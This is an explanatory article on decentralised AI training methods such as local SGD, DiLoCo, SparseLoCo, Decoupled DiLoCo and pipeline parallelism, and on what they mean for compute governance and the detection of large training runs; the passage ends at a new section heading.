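# Decentralised AI training and compute governance

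## What is decentralised training, and why do governments watch large data centres?

Decentralised training means training one AI model on hardware at several distant sites. Developers have usually put all the chips for a large model in a single data centre and joined them with very fast cables. Newer methods can use sites in different cities, and in some experiments on different continents, with only ordinary internet connections between them.

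Decentralised training matters to governments because much existing and proposed AI regulation focuses on large data centres. These are easy to find because they can use as much electricity as a city, and few firms can afford the chips to fill one. Compute governance means regulating AI by tracking or limiting the chips and computing power ("compute") it needs. Whether this can still work when training is decentralised depends largely on engineering, starting with what happens in a training run.

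### Inside a training run

A language model is a very large mathematical function. It takes in text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. How it calculates these probabilities depends on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that start out random and are adjusted during training. A large model has hundreds of billions of them.

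At each step, the chips run a batch of text through the model and measure how far its predictions are from the tokens that follow. They then work backwards through the model, layer by layer, to compute the gradient, which shows the direction to change each parameter to reduce the error. The software adjusts every parameter slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch. After a great many repetitions, the developer has a pre-trained model, which further stages of training turn into a chatbot or an agent.

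Engineers count the work in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A rule of thumb gives the total for a pre-training run:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 has a simple origin. On the way forward, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The way back costs about twice as much, because the chips must work out how the error depends on the parameters and also on the intermediate results between layers. That adds 4. (The rule ignores some smaller terms, and for models that use only part of their parameters on any one token, only the active ones count.)

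By the rule, training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents the research group's database of AI data centres, gives the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, as about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the low numerical precision that most frontier training runs use. At 40% of that speed, one H100 would need about 1,400 years to train the model, while 20,000 working together without failures or delays would need 26 days.

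Coordinating the chips is the hard part. In the simplest scheme, data parallelism, several full copies of the model (replicas) each process a different share of the batch. Each replica computes a slightly different gradient, and the replicas have to average their gradients before updating any parameters, or they would become different models. A gradient contains one number per parameter, so at two bytes a number, each replica of the model above has to share 800 gigabytes at every step. According to *Beyond A Single AI Cluster*, a survey of the field by Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), internet providers mostly offer at least 10 gigabits per second on their main links. At 10 gigabits per second, transferring 800 gigabytes takes more than ten minutes. The arithmetic for the step might take a few seconds, so the chips would sit idle nearly all the time.

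A replica of this size also does not fit on one chip. Its parameters alone would fill the memory of about ten H100s, so a group of chips has to share each replica and pass intermediate results back and forth within every step. In a conventional run, chips update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's news article *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Distance slows this exchange by adding delay that more bandwidth cannot remove. Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, told Transformer that every connection along the route adds a fixed delay, and that light in optical fibre travels at only two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. Dong and colleagues put the delay between the United States and Australia at up to 200 milliseconds, and long-distance links in general at 10 to 100 times slower than the links between chips inside a cluster.

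A cluster is a group of chips joined by fast connections so that they work, in effect, as one machine. Developers put each large cluster in a single building or campus because for years there was no other good way to train a large model.

### Linked data centres, open networks and small sites

There are three quite different reasons to spread a run out, and they lead to different arrangements.

A large company that runs short of electricity or space at one location may use several of its own big sites for a single training run. We call this arrangement linked data centres. OpenAI did this for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, although neither has said how far apart the sites were.

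In an open network, many independent owners pool their machines over the internet. They usually want, for political or commercial reasons, to build models that no big technology company controls. The start-up Prime Intellect coordinated the best-known early example, the training of INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model.

Small-site training has a different purpose. One owner spreads a large run over many sites, each too small for anyone to notice or for the law to require its registration. It is a form of compute structuring, the splitting of a workload into parts that each fall below a reporting limit. (Banking has an old equivalent, in which a customer breaks up a cash deposit to stay under the sum that triggers a report.)

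The terminology is inconsistent. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call the company version "distributed" and the community version "decentralised". Dong and colleagues call both "decentralized" but distinguish an "organizational" kind from a "community-driven" one. Journalists mostly use "decentralized" for either. The broad sense, which covers all three arrangements, is the most convenient because the same technical advances help all of them.

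Kryś and colleagues do have a good reason for wanting two words. A company with five campuses still has a head office that a regulator can telephone, and an open network may have nobody in charge. They sort training runs by how many parties supply the computing power and how many places it sits in:

| | One location | Many locations |
|---|---|---|
| One party | Centralised (Grok 3) | Distributed (GPT-4.5) |
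| Many parties | Multi-party centralised (no known example) | Decentralised (INTELLECT-1) |

Kryś and colleagues define decentralised training as having no central coordinating entity, but they acknowledge that no training protocol had become fully decentralised when they wrote in mid-2025. INTELLECT-1 is in the bottom-right cell because it is moving towards full decentralisation, though it has not reached it.

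The grid has no separate cell for small-site training. Because it involves one party and many locations, it shares a cell with GPT-4.5. That grouping is reasonable as engineering, but a regulator would care most about how big each site is and whether the owner has told anyone about it, and the grid shows neither. Kryś and colleagues treat small-site training separately, as a risk that the new methods increase. They say these methods make it "significantly more feasible" to split a run in parallel across cloud providers, but that they do not know how likely anyone is to try.

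### Why regulate the chips?

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest case for compute governance. Its 19 authors came from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and a number of universities. The paper starts with the inputs to a model, which are data, algorithms, compute, and the people who put these together. A government that wants some control over powerful AI has to influence at least one of them, and the paper finds that compute offers the best means of control, for four reasons.

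A large training cluster is detectable because it holds tens of thousands of chips in an industrial building, which can cover several football fields and needs cooling, a power supply and permits.

Compute is also excludable: whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. No one can control a published algorithm this way. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.

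It is quantifiable: an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good unit for talent.

The supply chain for advanced AI chips also depends on very few companies, as *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the specialised packaging that AI chips need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. A government with influence over these few firms therefore has influence over the production of nearly every advanced AI chip.

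Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four counts, and rate data, algorithms and talent high on none. These ratings are their own judgement, not measurements, but the ordering is hard to dispute, since a file can be copied without the original going missing.

Most industries face rules on how their products are used. The paper's reason for regulating how AI models are made is that their use is too easy to hide. Running one copy of a finished model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training it takes thousands, and a thief or a careless developer can spread the weights around the world in an afternoon. Training is easier to regulate because it happens on a large scale and few people are responsible for it.

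According to the paper, governments that control compute can see who is able to build advanced models, steer computing power towards some uses or users, and enforce rules by withholding it. Some governments already base rules on compute. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Training the 400-billion-parameter model above would take more than three times that amount.

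The authors disagreed about how far to go. They warn that monitoring computation can expose private and commercial secrets, and that controlling access to computing gives a state a great deal of power, so they want small-scale computing left alone.

### What shows from outside

The largest sites have become very conspicuous. In March 2025 the largest was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 chips and a power requirement of 300 megawatts (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, 2025). By November 2026 the largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) was the site Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle. Its computing hardware alone accounts for about 1,037 megawatts, more than the average draw of the whole city of San Diego, which is about 800 megawatts. The record computing capacity for a single site rose from the equivalent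 of about 100,000 H100 chips in September 2024 to about 760,000 in May 2026, which Epoch AI describes as a doubling every seven months.

Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which has to be removed from the building. The cooling equipment makes a modern AI data centre recognisable in satellite images. Epoch AI's analysts look for rows of fans on the roof or alongside the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. They also use the fans to estimate the data centre's power. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and their model estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity. A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. Such a close match is unusual, and the group generally expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

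Paper records fill some of the gaps. Diesel generators pollute the air, so their owners usually need a permit, and in the United States the application is often public and lists the number and size of the generators. Chip sales can also be traced. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Cloud providers know even more about their own customers, because they bill each one according to which chips it rents and for how long.

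None of this reveals what the chips are doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes satellite images as an independent check on what companies announce, but notes that they cannot show the hardware indoors. Power readings are ambiguous too, because a climate simulation or a financial model can also draw heavy, steady current, as Ansari (2026) observes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. No published study reports how often a power-based test for AI training would raise a false alarm. Coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database held 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%, and it finds sites below 100 megawatts harder to spot. These results come from outsiders working mainly from public sources, whereas a government can demand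 documents and send inspectors.

### The assumption underneath

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that compute governance works better when a given capability takes a lot of compute, when compute is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. Better algorithms and cheaper chips weaken the first two conditions every year. Their partial answer is that last year's capabilities get cheaper, but the most capable models keep requiring more compute. As long as greater scale keeps improving models, they argue, a small number of rich developers will remain at the frontier, where regulators can see them.

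That answer addresses how much compute a training run needs, but it doesn't help if the compute can be anywhere. The paper notes in a footnote that decentralised training might undermine detectability if it became more viable. Two years later, Ansari listed distributed training among the main threats to compute-based governance. Regulators who rely on fans, permits and power use to find training sites are assuming that a powerful model needs a large, concentrated site.

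## How can copies of a model be trained far apart and kept in step?

Data parallelism is difficult to use between distant sites because the gradients are large. The method otherwise seems a natural way to divide a training run, since the replicas only have to agree on an average gradient at the end of each step.

An example in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) shows how bad this gets. Take a model the size of the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3, with 671 billion parameters, and connect the nodes by home internet lines that upload about 60 megabits per second. At every update, each node sends its gradient and receives the average, at 32 bits per number:

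2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which is roughly 235,000 updates in batches of about 63 million tokens. If synchronising the nodes took 8 days per update, communication alone would take about 5,000 years. The largest model that could synchronise within ten minutes over the same connection has about 600 million parameters.

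The nodes can reduce the total traffic in two ways, by synchronising less often or by sending fewer bits each time. Some methods also let the chips keep training while the data is on its way, so the traffic doesn't hold up the run, though the amount of data stays the same.

### Local SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the basic training loop. Each step moves the model's parameters slightly against the gradient of the loss on a random batch of data. In local SGD, each copy of the model takes several of these steps on its own, and then the copies average their parameters.

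Stich (2018), in *Local SGD Converges Fast and Communicates Little*, worked out how long "a while" can be. Write θᵣ for the parameters of replica r, gᵣ for the gradient it has just computed, and η for the step size. On most steps, each replica updates only itself:

θᵣ ← θᵣ − η gᵣ

On every H-th step, all the replicas take the average instead:

θᵣ ← average over all replicas of (θᵣ − η gᵣ)

If H is 1, the replicas never differ, and the method is ordinary data parallelism. If H is the length of the whole run, the sites train separate models and average them once, at the end.

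A larger H saves communication but gives the replicas more time to drift apart, and the further they drift, the less their gradients have to do with one another. Stich proved how much drift is harmless for a simplified class of problems. With R replicas and T steps, and leaving out constants and smaller terms, the remaining error is

error ≈ 1/(R × T) + H²/T²

The first part comes from random noise in the gradients, which averaging over more replicas reduces. The second part comes from drift and does no lasting harm as long as it is no larger than the first, so H can be as large as about √(T/R). For a run of a million steps (T) on 16 replicas (R), H would be 250 steps between synchronisations, although the formula leaves out constants that could change this figure a lot.

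The proof covers only convex problems, where the error surface is a bowl with a single lowest point, and a neural network's error surface doesn't have this shape. Stich cites a separate analysis of non-convex problems with a much stricter limit, T^(1/4)/R^(3/4), which would allow only about 4 steps between synchronisations in the same example. Before 2023, most experiments synchronised at least once every 20 steps, and a large study of image classifiers found that local SGD struggled at scale. The theory didn't show whether language models would train well with hundreds of steps between synchronisations.

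### DiLoCo

They do, if the replicas combine their work in a better way than plain averaging. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a method that Google DeepMind and others have been extending ever since. Training goes in rounds:

1. Every replica starts from the same shared parameters, θ.
2. Each replica takes H inner steps on its own share of the data and ends up at its own parameters, θᵣ.
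3. Each replica computes its pseudo-gradient, Δᵣ = θ − θᵣ, and the replicas average these to get Δ.
4. An outer optimiser uses Δ to update θ, and every replica starts the next round from the result.

For the inner steps, the method uses AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models. AdamW keeps two running averages for each parameter and uses them to adjust the size of that parameter's steps. The outer step treats Δ as if it were a gradient. Since Δ is the old parameters minus the new ones, subtracting it moves the shared model the way the replicas went. The outer optimiser, Nesterov momentum, does this with a memory, m:

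m ← β m + Δ

θ ← θ − α (Δ + β m)

Here m is a running total of past pseudo-gradients in which older rounds count for less. If several rounds push a parameter the same way, m builds up and the parameter moves further, whereas pushes in opposite directions cancel out. With α = 1 and β = 0, past rounds no longer count and the outer step becomes θ − Δ, which is the average of the replicas' parameters, as in local SGD. Douillard and colleagues found that an outer step without momentum performed poorly, and they settled on α = 0.7 and β = 0.9. They guess that momentum helps because each pseudo-gradient covers hundreds of steps.

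It may seem odd that one can average separately trained networks at all. Douillard and colleagues drew on research into merging models, which had found that networks branching off from the same trained parameters often still work when someone averages them. In DiLoCo the replicas branch off again at the start of every round. (The method also worked from a random start, with only a slight loss.)

A round has 500 inner steps by default, so the sites exchange data every few minutes instead of several times a second. In the 671-billion-parameter example, this cuts the number of exchanges from 235,000 to 470 and the communication time from 5,000 years to about ten.

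Ten years is still far too long, and DiLoCo leaves several problems unsolved. Each exchange is as large as before, because a pseudo-gradient has as many numbers as a gradient. The data is also sent all at once, and the replicas sit idle until the transfer finishes. Fast replicas have to wait for slow ones. Using more than eight replicas brought little further improvement, partly because combining so many separate paths has the same effect as training on too large a batch. The largest model in these first experiments had only 400 million parameters.

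### Streaming DiLoCo

Just over a year later, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, tried to reduce the bursts of traffic and the waiting. They divided the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronised each fragment on its own schedule. With two fragments and H = 100, the first synchronises at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the second at steps 150, 250 and 350. Each fragment still trains for 100 steps between synchronisations, so the total traffic stays the same, but the peak is lower, by a factor of 8 for a 24-layer model with three layers per fragment.

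The replicas also stop waiting for the answer. A replica sends off its fragment, trains on for a few steps, and only then takes in the combined version. By that time its own copy has moved on, so it mixes the two:

new fragment = a × local version + (1 − a) × shared version

If a = 0, the replica discards the changes it made to the fragment during the delay, and if a = 1, it ignores the other replicas' changes. Douillard and colleagues tried values of 0 and 0.5 and found that quality barely fell with delays of up to ten steps. They advise a limit of five steps because longer delays gained them little extra computing time.

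Finally, they used fewer bits for each value in the pseudo-gradient, a technique called quantisation. Each value gets 4 bits, one for the sign and three for the exponent, which in effect rounds it to plus or minus a power of two. The replicas convert the values back to 32 bits before adding them, which keeps rounding errors from accumulating in the sum.

Together these changes cut total traffic for a 1-billion-parameter model by a factor of 400 compared with data parallelism. Synchronising every 100 steps gives a factor of 100, and using 4-bit values gives the remaining factor of 4 if the data-parallel run sends 16-bit gradients. Douillard and colleagues calculated that, on a 1-gigabit link, the run would take 0.88 hours with their method and 109 hours with data parallelism. An infinitely fast link would only reduce the time to 0.67 hours.

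The fragments lower the peak and also help keep training stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested the overlap without them, so that the replicas took in a whole model's worth of slightly old parameters at once. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way broke down after about 900 steps, and after about 500 with the settings from the Streaming DiLoCo paper. The researchers had some interest in this result because they were proposing a competing method, but they had checked the details of their version with the Streaming DiLoCo authors. Changing a few layers at a time probably lets the rest of the network adjust.

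In the same experiments, overlap hardly helped on slow connections. Overlapping a transfer with five steps of computing hides only the data sent during those steps, which is a small part of a transfer that takes hours. In Douillard and colleagues' simulations, the full method kept the chips busy 95% of the time with a link of 1 to 5 gigabits per second, for models of up to 100 billion parameters. Data parallelism needed 100 to 300 gigabits per second. The method greatly reduces the bandwidth a company needs to link its data centres, but the requirement is still at least 16 times the bandwidth of the home line in the example. On that line, each synchronisation of the 671-billion-parameter model would take about a day at 4 bits per value, and the synchronisations would take between six and seven years in total over the whole run.

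### SparseLoCo

A slow line therefore calls for smaller messages. Top-k sparsification shrinks them by sending only the k largest values in the pseudo-gradient and treating the rest as zero. Douillard and colleagues tried this for Streaming DiLoCo and found it clearly worse than rounding. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2026) made it work with SparseLoCo, a method they present in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*.

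Their method relies on error feedback, which means that each replica keeps what it didn't send and adds it to the next message. Replica r stores the leftovers in a buffer, eᵣ, with one number per parameter. After its inner steps it does the following:

eᵣ ← β eᵣ + Δᵣ

message = Q(top-k(eᵣ))

eᵣ ← eᵣ − message

Q stands for quantisation, and β is 0.95, so old leftovers slowly fade. All the replicas then average the messages, multiply the average by a step size α, and subtract the result from the shared parameters.

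Suppose the inner steps shift a parameter by 1 unit every round, and a value must exceed 3 to be among the k largest. The buffer holds 1 after the first round, 1.95 after the second, 2.85 after the third and 3.71 after the fourth, when the replica sends it. The buffer thus eventually lets through small but persistent changes that would otherwise be lost every round.

Adding top-k to DiLoCo fails even with error feedback. Sarfi and colleagues think the outer momentum causes this by retaining the few large values that were sent, which then dominate later updates. They removed the outer momentum and let the leftover buffer take over its role, since both are fading sums of past pseudo-gradients. To test whether the buffer could do this, they gave each replica of an ordinary DiLoCo run its own momentum, which is mathematically equivalent because the average of the replicas' sums equals the sum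 of their averages. They then deleted the largest quarter of the momentum entries after every round, much as top-k removes the values it sends from the buffer. The resulting model was almost exactly as good as one trained with ordinary DiLoCo, while a run with no outer momentum at all was clearly worse.

This explains why sending less gives a better model, up to a point. If a replica sends everything, nothing stays in the buffer, and the method is the same as DiLoCo without momentum. Too little information gets through if it sends almost nothing. When the replicas synchronised every 15 steps, the best share to send was around 3%.

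SparseLoCo can also use harsher quantisation. It sorts the selected values into four bins and sends each value's bin number, which takes 2 bits, along with a short table of what each bin stands for. This did no measurable harm to SparseLoCo. In Google's tests of the DiLoCo version described below, which has no error feedback, 2 bits raised the model's loss (its prediction error) by 32%, while 4 bits barely raised it. SparseLoCo probably tolerates 2 bits because its buffer stores the rounding errors as well as the unsent values. For a model with 512 million parameters, one SparseLoCo message is about 17 megabytes, compared with 512 for DiLoCo at 8 bits per value and about 1,000 for a 16-bit gradient.

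A sparse message has to include the position of each value it contains, and the positions can easily take up more space than the values. SparseLoCo limits this overhead by dividing each large table of parameters into blocks of 64 × 64, or 4,096 values, and picking the largest values within each block. A position within a block takes 12 bits, because 4,096 is 2¹², while a position in a single list of 72 billion parameters would take 37.

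Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a model of that size over the internet and reported that it compressed the pseudo-gradients more than 146-fold. The figure follows from their settings. They sent 64 values from every block, each with 2 bits for the value and 12 for its position:

64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

The same block at full 32-bit precision takes

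4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

and 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146. Measured against 16-bit numbers, which many runs use for their gradients, the factor would be 73.

Positions take up six-sevenths of the message. In theory, 7.36 bits per position would be enough, which would raise the compression to about 219-fold. Sarfi and colleagues built a code that comes close to this minimum and report that it takes negligible time to run. But Lidin and colleagues, who include some of the same people, found that such coding caused a noticeable slowdown, and kept to the plain 12 bits per position.

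The Covenant-72B participants synchronised once every 30 inner steps, so each uploaded about 4,400 times less data than in a data-parallel run with 32-bit gradients. With the same settings, the 671-billion-parameter model would need about 41 minutes of uploading per round on the 60-megabit line, or a little over seven months for the whole run. These estimates assume that the method works as well for a model nine times the size of Covenant-72B. They exclude downloads, which grow with the number of participants because each one fetches every other participant's messages.

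SparseLoCo and Streaming DiLoCo can be combined. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model, Sarfi and colleagues sent the sparse messages in three parts at different times, which cut peak communication to a third without changing the result. But both methods still require every replica to finish its inner steps, or drop out of the round, before the shared model can be updated.

### Decoupled DiLoCo

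Keeping copies of a model in lockstep gets harder as a run grows, because chips break. If each chip fails once a year on average, a run on 150,000 chips has a failure about every three and a half minutes, and in a conventional run a single failure stops all the other chips. To address this, Google presented a method in April 2026 that lets each copy run at its own pace, without guaranteeing that all copies agree at fixed moments (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*).

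Each replica, together with its chips, is called a learner. A learner takes inner steps without stopping to wait. For each fragment of the model, it counts the steps it has taken and the tokens it has processed since that fragment's last update, and reports these counts to a central synchroniser, the "syncer". When an updated fragment arrives, the learner overwrites its own copy and continues training.

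The syncer holds the shared parameters and the outer optimiser's memory. Its work is light enough to run on ordinary processors, without AI chips. In the team's experiments, the model is split into 24 fragments, and the syncer handles one at each step. It collects the learners' copies of that fragment, combines them, takes an outer step and sends out the result.

It doesn't wait for every learner. It needs only a minimum quorum, K, which in most of the experiments was a single learner. A learner that has crashed or fallen behind misses the round, and the others don't notice. But if the syncer always went ahead with the first learner to report, it would waste the work of others that were seconds away from finishing. So it adds a grace window, which it fits into time that would otherwise go unused. The learners can train for τ steps while a fragment is in transit, which leaves some slack:

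slack = τ × time per step − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronise)

The syncer uses only part of the slack to wait for latecomers. Suppose that τ is 2, a step takes 10 seconds, the quorum takes 4 and synchronisation takes 6. The slack is then 2 × 10 − 4 − 6 = 10 seconds, and the syncer might wait for up to 8 of them without delaying anyone. Without this wait, training with a quorum of one on a mixture of older and newer chips produced much worse models.

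Learners that run at different speeds will have done different amounts of work when the syncer collects their fragments. It therefore weights each contribution:

weight = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

The first factor gives more weight to learners that have processed more data, and the second to those with larger batches, whose gradients are less noisy. Suppose one learner has processed 24 million tokens in 24 steps, or 1 million per step. With both factors in millions of tokens, its weight is 24 × 1 = 24. A slower learner that has completed 12 steps with the same batch size has a weight of 12 × 1 = 12. A third has lost half its chips and completed 24 steps with half-size batches. It has also processed 12 million tokens, but its weight is only 12 × 0.5 = 6.

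The averaging needed a repair as well. The Decoupled DiLoCo team noticed that pseudo-gradients from different learners point in almost unrelated directions, nearly at right angles to one another. The average of M such arrows, all equally long, is only 1/√M as long as each of them, which is 35% for 8 learners and 25% for 16. The size of the outer step would thus depend on how many learners took part. For most of the model, the team averages the lengths and the directions separately and then multiplies them:

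combined pseudo-gradient = average length × average direction

The average direction always has length 1, so the step stays about the same size whoever turns up.

The method keeps the low bandwidth requirement of Streaming DiLoCo. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), reports a simulated requirement of 0.84 gigabits per second across eight data centres, against 198 for data parallelism. Douillard's team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, with 2 to 5 gigabits per second between them. Model quality in the tests was close to that of ordinary training.

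One drawback of this method is that random network delays affect which learners contribute to each update, so no two runs are the same unless the syncer logs every event and replays the log. Another is that it relies on a central syncer to send learners their updates. In SparseLoCo, every participant instead downloads the messages and computes the outer step itself.

### Every site needs the whole model

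All of these methods are forms of data parallelism, so every node has to hold a full copy of the model. Compression reduces how much data the nodes send each other but not how much they have to store.

Training copies far apart takes extra memory. Douillard and colleagues count three numbers per parameter for ordinary training: the parameter itself and AdamW's two running averages. DiLoCo adds a copy of the shared parameters and the outer momentum, raising the total to five and the memory requirement by two-thirds. Streaming DiLoCo avoids most of the increase because the chips only need the extra numbers for the fragment that is about to synchronise, and the rest can stay in the host computer's cheaper memory. For a model with 100 billion parameters, this adds 20 gigabytes to the roughly 1,117 already on the AI chips. Lidin and colleagues did something similar for Covenant-72B by swapping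 the leftover buffer and AdamW's averages in and out of the chips' memory, since a node never needs both at once.

These tricks remove the extra memory burden, but each node still has to store the original three numbers per parameter. At 4 bytes a number, that comes to about 8 terabytes for the 671-billion-parameter model, or the memory of roughly 100 H100s, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. Lower precision would reduce this, but not to anything near what a home computer can hold. Even for Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues expected each participant to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are newer and larger than the H100. The chips within a node can split the replica because they have fast connections. For smaller machines to take part, the run has to split the model across the slow connections between nodes too.

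## How can the model itself, and the later stages of training, be split up?

Engineers can split a model in two ways. The first divides every layer across several machines, which then have to exchange results at each layer. *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024) gives this traffic as the main reason that large clusters need links approaching a terabyte per second. The second, pipeline parallelism, keeps each layer whole and places successive layers on different machines. Each machine then exchanges data only with its neighbours in the sequence, so this method suits slow connections much better.

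### A pipeline of machines

A model can be trained without any one machine holding all of it. Suppose four machines each hold a quarter of the layers. The first runs the text through its layers and sends the results, called activations, to the second. The activations for each token are a list of numbers whose length equals the width of the model's layers. The process repeats until the fourth machine, which predicts the next tokens and measures the error. Gradients then pass back along the line. Each machine calculates how the error depends on the activations it received and sends the result to the machine before it, which uses it to calculate the gradients for its own parameters.

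The trouble is that the second machine has nothing to do until the first has finished, and the first then waits for the gradients to come back. To shorten these gaps, engineers cut each batch into m smaller pieces and send them down the line one after another. If k machines all take equally long over each piece, and transfers take no time, then

idle share = (k − 1) ÷ (m + k − 1)

With four machines, each is idle 75% of the time when there is one piece and 20% of the time when there are 12. Memory limits how many pieces can be in progress at once, and slow links add more idle time while machines wait for data.

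A fixed line of machines also runs only as fast as its slowest machine and stops when any machine fails. *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) replaces each machine with a group of machines holding the same layers. A machine can send its activations to any member of the next group, and faster members receive more work. If one drops out, the others take over its share, and every few minutes machines move from underused groups to overloaded ones. Members of a group still have to average their gradients, but only for their own layers.

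### Why wide layers help

SWARM relies on the fact that a wider layer needs much more computing but only a little more communication. A standard layer of width d has about 12d² parameters, so running one token forward through it takes about 24d² FLOP, leaving out a part that depends on the length of the text. The layer passes on d numbers:

FLOP per number sent ≈ 24d² ÷ d = 24d

Two of the widths that Ryabinin and colleagues tested show the effect:

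| Layer width | Parameters per layer | FLOP per token | Numbers sent per token | FLOP per number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 201 million | 0.4 billion | 4,096 | 98,000 |
| 12,288 | 1.8 billion | 3.6 billion | 12,288 | 295,000 |

Tripling the width triples the traffic and multiplies the computing by nine, so the chips spend a larger share of their time working. Ryabinin and colleagues call this the square-cube law, because in their simplified version the batch grows along with the layer, and traffic then grows with the square of the width and computing with the cube. (Data parallelism has no such advantage, because its gradients grow as fast as the model does.)

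A test of the law used 12 layers on 12 servers, joined by 500-megabit links. The chips were busy 32.1% of the time at the smaller width and 82.1% at the larger. Tripling the ratio of computing to traffic should raise the 32.1% to between 59%, if chips couldn't compute during transfers, and 96%, if the two overlapped perfectly. With 100 milliseconds of delay, roughly the delay between continents, the measured figures fell to 14.9% and 60.2%.

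Ryabinin and colleagues also trained a language model for about four weeks on 400 cheap cloud machines that the provider could take back at any time. The model learned about as well as one trained conventionally on 128 better chips. But its design was unusual in that each group of 16 layers shared one set of parameters. In a separate speed test on the same machines, that design ran at 92% of the speed possible with a perfect network, compared with 46% for a model with ordinary layers.

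Faster chips make the network problem worse. At the H100 speed used earlier, a chip holding one layer of width 12,288 could train on about 74,000 tokens a second. For each token, a machine in the middle of the line has to upload two lists of 12,288 numbers, activations in one direction and gradients in the other. At 16 bits a number, a 60-megabit home connection can handle only about 150 tokens a second. Wide layers alone are therefore far from enough to keep a fast chip busy on a home connection.

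### Compressing the activations

Compression methods that work for gradients don't transfer well to activations, because an error in the activations passes into every later layer and can grow, whereas an error in a compressed gradient slightly worsens one update. In *Subspace Networks*, Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues (2025) tried to compress activations 100-fold by keeping only the largest values or by using a standard low-rank approximation, but training failed. Rounding can't compress them that much, because even cutting a 16-bit number to one bit shrinks it only 16-fold.

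Ramasinghe and colleagues' own method, which their company Pluralis Research calls Protocol Models, changes the model so that its activations take less data to send. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, each layer adds something to the list of numbers it receives and passes on the sum. Tables of parameters called projection matrices produce these additions. The method restricts the matrices' outputs to k chosen directions out of the d available. The sum of the additions then also lies in those k directions, however many layers a token has passed through, so k numbers describe it exactly.

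The sum also includes the token's starting values, its embedding, which doesn't fit into so few directions. The method gets round this by giving every machine a fixed table of embeddings, so that the sender can subtract the starting values and the receiver can add them back. Any later learning in the embeddings has to stay within the k directions. If X is the activations, E the fixed starting values (including those that mark each token's position) and U a shared d × k table of the chosen directions, then

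message = (X − E) U

X = message × Uᵀ + E

Uᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. In the main tests d was 4,096 and k was 40, so each token needed about 100 times fewer numbers. The gradients going back are compressed with the same U. The method also adjusts the directions slightly every 500 steps, and it modifies AdamW so that its updates keep the matrices in the permitted space.

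Nothing is lost in transit, but the restriction might limit what the model can learn. Ramasinghe and colleagues argue that it does little harm because the projection matrices of ordinary models drift towards a few directions anyway. In their test at the usual ratio of data to model size, a compressed model with 640 million parameters did marginally better than an uncompressed one. They also split an 8-billion-parameter model across four regions, with as little as 60 megabits per second between machines. It trained as fast as it did inside one region, while the same arrangement without compression was 13 times slower. This is good evidence on speed, but they tested quality on a much smaller model.

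These tests used modest chips. In the H100 example, 100-fold compression would raise the limit from 150 tokens a second to about 15,000, only a fifth of what the chip could handle. *ResBM* (2026) proposes another model design for low-bandwidth pipelines, and engineers are building it into IOTA, a production system for decentralised training.

Mixture-of-experts models can also be split by placing different experts on different nodes, so that no node has to store them all. Experts are alternative blocks of parameters within the model's layers, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Epoch AI names two such schemes, learning@home from 2020 and SPES from 2025. If an expert is on another node, a token's activations have to travel there and back, possibly at every layer. Ryabinin and colleagues noted that learning@home needed at least 1 gigabit per second and worked only for particular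 model designs.

### Reinforcement learning needs less coordination

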